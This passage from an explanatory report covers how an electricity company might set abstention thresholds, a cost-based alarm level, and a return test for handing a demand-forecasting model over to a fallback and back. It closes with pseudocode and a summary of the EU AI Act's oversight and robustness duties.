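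|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 0% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| Abstention rate of 10% | 9.6% | 3.1% | 3.9% |
| Cost of 10 per missed violation, 1 per false one | 7.3% | 1.8% | 4.8% |
| Separate 90% conformal guarantees for violations and compliant cases | 10.4% | 4.4% | 3.9% |

The cost rule made the fewest errors overall, although it also had a target abstention rate of 10% and often fell back on preset thresholds. The conformal rule made more errors because it was designed instead to keep the correct answer in its set for 90% of violations, and it came close to that for all 14 requirements. A rule with only an overall guarantee did so for just 37% of violations of one requirement. The photographs were synthetic, and each violated exactly one of the relevant requirements, so the error rates may be very different on real photographs.

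### Updating the threshold from feedback

The company could instead adjust its threshold as outcomes arrive. Lee, Jung and Park (2025) do this in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* for language models that answer questions and get only thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback. Their guarantee requires no assumptions about how the questions change.

The method starts with 1,000 possible thresholds, all with equal weight. For each question, it draws a threshold at random according to the weights and answers if the model's confidence is high enough. It then gives each threshold a loss of 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a correct answer, or the permitted error rate plus a small penalty for abstaining, and lowers the weight of thresholds with larger losses. If the model answers with a confidence of 0.7, the feedback applies to every threshold up to 0.7, because all of them would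 have released the same answer. The method therefore learns much faster than if it updated only the threshold it drew.

Even so, the guarantee needs a very long run, because the bound on the excess error rate shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. With 1,000 thresholds and 95% confidence, the bound allows the error rate to exceed its limit by about 7.5 percentage points after 30,000 questions, even if the model answers all of them. Reducing that excess to 1 point takes about 1.7 million questions. After a year of daily forecasts, the bound is 72 points, which is too loose to be useful.

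Actual results were much better than the bound. In a simulated conversation with a 10% limit, the error rate fell to about 11% after 15,000 questions, compared with 19% without abstention. Making 15,000 forecasts would take 20 months at one per hour or 41 years at one per day. The method also sometimes missed its target after longer runs. In one test with 60,000 questions, 80% of them from the harder of two datasets, GPT-5.4's error rate was 13.8%, above the 10% limit.

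The company learns the demand every evening even when it withholds a forecast, so it has more feedback than Lee and colleagues assume. The extra feedback wouldn't shorten the wait much, because the bound with full feedback shrinks at the same rate. For daily forecasts, setting a threshold on old data and checking it with a separate monitor is more practical.

### An alarm level for the whole model

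The restarted monitor raises an alarm when the gamblers' total wealth reaches a level h. The best level depends on how much harm false alarms and delays cause.

*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) gives the two results needed to set the alarm level, h. A sound model runs for at least h forecasts on average before a false alarm. After a harmful shift, the delay before an alarm is roughly (ln h)/K, where K is the average growth in the logarithm of wealth per forecast. When false alarms are rare, no method with the same false-alarm guarantee can be much faster.

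Let C be the cost of a false alarm, r the probability that a harmful shift arrives at any given forecast, and D the extra cost of each forecast between the shift and the alarm. The average cost per forecast is then about

C/h + rD(ln h)/K.

Its slope with respect to h is −C/h² + rD/(Kh), which is zero when

h = CK/(rD).

Suppose a false alarm costs £50,000, each forecast after a shift costs an extra £4,000, and harmful shifts come once in 500 forecasts on average. In thousands of pounds, C is 50, D is 4 and r is 0.002. If shifts raise the miss rate from 10% to 30%, K is 0.154 with the best fixed bet. The best alarm level is then about £960, with a delay of about 45 forecasts. Changing one input at a time gives:

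| Change | Alarm level | Delay in forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | £960 | 45 |
| A false alarm costs £200,000 | £3,850 | 54 |
| Shifts are ten times rarer | £9,600 | 60 |
| Each late forecast costs £20,000 | £190 | 34 |
| The miss rate rises only to 20% | £280 | 127 |
| The miss rate rises only to 16% | £110 | 270 |

The company doesn't need precise inputs, because halving the alarm level from £960 raises the average cost by only about 4%, and doubling it by about 2.5%. Setting the level at £20, as for a monitor started only once, would make the cost more than six times as high. If in doubt, the company should choose a higher level, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of h.

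When shifts are rare, the monitor's total multiplied by r is roughly the odds that a shift has already happened. At the alarm level of £960, the odds are about 2 to 1, so about one alarm in three would be false. Waiting for more certainty would do more harm than the false alarms it prevented.

The formula relies on several approximations. False alarms are usually rarer than the guarantee implies, so a slightly lower level would do. The delay estimate assumes that the company has chosen the right bet for the shift, and the delay will be longer if the shift is smaller than expected. The formula also assumes that delays are short compared with the time between shifts, which is wrong for the last row of the table, where the delay is more than half of that time.

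It also assumes that every late forecast does the same amount of harm. If the harm compounds instead, Halme and Koivunen describe a modified CUSUM monitor that in effect multiplies the wealth by a constant slightly above 1 after each forecast, so it raises alarms sooner.

Factories have set quality-control alarms based on cost for decades. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) extends a 1986 cost model by Lorenzen and Vance, which includes the cost of searching for a fault that doesn't exist. The electricity company should likewise include in C the staff time spent on such searches.

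### The return test

After a handover, somebody has to decide when the model may return. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that engineers have paid little attention to this decision. In the traditional design for safety-critical machines, once a simple controller takes over from an advanced one, it never hands control back.

The company can keep running the model in the background and score its finite intervals each evening. The return test reverses the bet, so the gambler now wins when the model does well. Timans and colleagues multiply the gambler's wealth by 1 + λ(ε − z) after each forecast, where z is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit.

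Suppose the model may return once there is good evidence that its miss rate is below 20%. If the true rate is 10%, the best bet is 0.625, which multiplies wealth by 1.125 after a hit and by 0.5 after a miss. The logarithm of wealth then grows on average by

0.9 × ln 1.125 + 0.1 × ln 0.5 ≈ 0.037

per forecast, so reaching £20 takes about 82 forecasts. Even a perfect run takes 26, and each miss cancels about six hits. If the probability of a miss is always at least 20%, the model has at most a 5% chance of ever returning.

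The company can't test for a miss rate below 10%, because a sound model with a rate of exactly 10% would almost never pass. Testing against a limit of 15% would take about 275 forecasts, while a limit of 30% would take only 26. The 20% limit balances the risk of delaying a repaired model's return against the risk of bringing back a bad one.

A model can also pass because conditions have become easier. If it failed in a July heatwave, it could pass in October without any repair. The company should therefore count only days like the ones when it failed, or bring the model back for mild days and keep the fallback for hot ones.

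### Why leaving and returning need different thresholds

Suppose the company instead used one threshold, handing over whenever the miss rate in the last 30 forecasts was above 15% and returning whenever it was below. If the model's true miss rate were 15%, chance alone would move the observed rate by about 6.5 percentage points either way. The company would keep switching, and would pay to change its schedules each time.

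Separate thresholds for handover and return keep noise from causing repeated switching if the gap between them is wider than the range of the noise. If chance never moves the estimate by more than 5 points either way, the estimate can't cross two thresholds more than 10 points apart unless the true rate changes. *Eureka* (2026) uses this method to stop software agents from alternating between two ways of working. *Predictive Bayesian Arbitration* (2026) uses it for computer clusters with a backup. A cluster switches only when the estimated risk is clearly above or below a central value.

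The two bets create a similar gap between the miss rates for leaving and returning. The leaving bet's wealth tends to grow only if the miss rate is above about 19%, and the return bet's only if it is below about 15%. Between those rates, a model tends to keep its current status, although the daily restarts mean a leaving alarm will come eventually. The Basel Committee's attribution test also has a stricter limit for returning than for leaving.

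Another safeguard is a minimum time under the fallback. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) recommends one for robots, because rapid switching between two controllers can make a machine unstable even if each is stable alone. The return test already imposes a minimum of 26 forecasts.

That wait makes false alarms more expensive. If the fallback costs £4,000 a day more than a sound model, an 82-day wait costs £328,000, far more than the £50,000 assumed earlier. The £50,000 figure is realistic only if staff can recognise and reverse a false alarm within about two weeks. If the model can return only by passing the return test, the alarm level should be about £6,300, which raises the delay from 45 to 57 forecasts.

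### The combined procedure

To combine the three thresholds, the company can let the engineer decide on days when it doubts a single forecast, and use last week's demand as the forecast during a full handover.

```
Fixed in advance:
    variance limit = 90,000 MW²
    alarm level    = 6,300
    return level   = 20
Start with mode = MODEL, S = 0, R = 1

Every morning:
    run the model: forecast, 90% interval, estimated variance
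    run the fallback: last week's demand
    eligible = (estimated variance ≤ 90,000)
    if mode = FALLBACK: issue the fallback's forecast
    else if eligible:   issue the model's forecast
    else:               let the engineer decide

Every evening:
    record the losses of the model and the fallback
    if eligible:
        miss = (demand fell outside the model's interval)
        if mode = MODEL:
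            S = (S + 1) × (3 if miss, otherwise 0.78)
            if S ≥ 6,300:
                tell staff to investigate
                if the fallback lost less over the last 30 eligible days:
                    mode = FALLBACK, R = 1
                S = 0
        else:
            R = R × (0.5 if miss, otherwise 1.125)
            if R ≥ 20 and the model lost less than the fallback
                    since R was last set to 1:
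                mode = MODEL, S = 0

Whenever staff change the model during a handover: R = 1
```

The monitor ignores days on which the model would have abstained, so a heatwave can't set off the alarm if it raises the estimated variance enough to make the model abstain. The new factories can set it off because they cause misses on days when the estimated variance is low. If they raise the miss rate to 37%, the alarm goes off after about 35 eligible forecasts, or about six weeks if 80% of days are eligible. Once staff have corrected the model, the return test takes about 82 more eligible forecasts, or 15 weeks.

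The procedure also compares the model's losses with the fallback's, because an alarm doesn't show that the fallback is better. Thirty days are too few for a precise comparison, but enough to prevent a handover to a much worse fallback. If the fallback fails the comparison, the company can widen the model's intervals while staff investigate.

Staff need to reset R after each repair because the earlier record belongs to a different model. But each new version then has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If staff tried ten versions that were all still bad, the chance that at least one passed could be about 40%. The company should limit the number of attempts or raise the return level after each one.

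### Who should fix the numbers

The people who deal with the consequences of bad forecasts can best estimate C and D. At the electricity company, those are the staff who schedule the power stations and buy reserve capacity. The engineer should say how many forecasts they can handle, and the forecasting team can estimate K and r from past shifts. Someone outside that team should approve the final numbers, because the team has a reason to prefer thresholds that keep its model in use.

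The company should agree on the thresholds before deployment. Yu and Liu's certificate requires users to fix their limits before looking at the data used to certify the model, and a wealth process loses its guarantee if someone lowers the alarm level after seeing the total. The company will still need to revise the thresholds as costs change, which it could do once a year, applying the new values only to later forecasts.

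### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including safety components in the supply of electricity. A demand forecast used only for planning may fall outside that group, but one that automatically controls supply is more likely to be included.

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or override their output, and stop them. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must also declare these systems' accuracy in the instructions for use and make the systems as resilient as possible to errors and faults. They may do this through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans".

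A fallback is therefore one permitted way to meet the robustness requirement. Neither article gives a miss rate, an alarm level or a condition for return, so the company would have to set these itself. If the provider declared 90% interval coverage, a 10% miss rate would be a natural limit for the monitor.

These duties don't apply yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates, which replace the original date of 2 August 2026:

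| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses listed in the Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into products under EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |

The December 2027 date covers critical infrastructure, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes substantially afterwards. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the regulation doesn't define a substantial change, so a company that retrains an older model after an alarm may not know whether the new duties apply.
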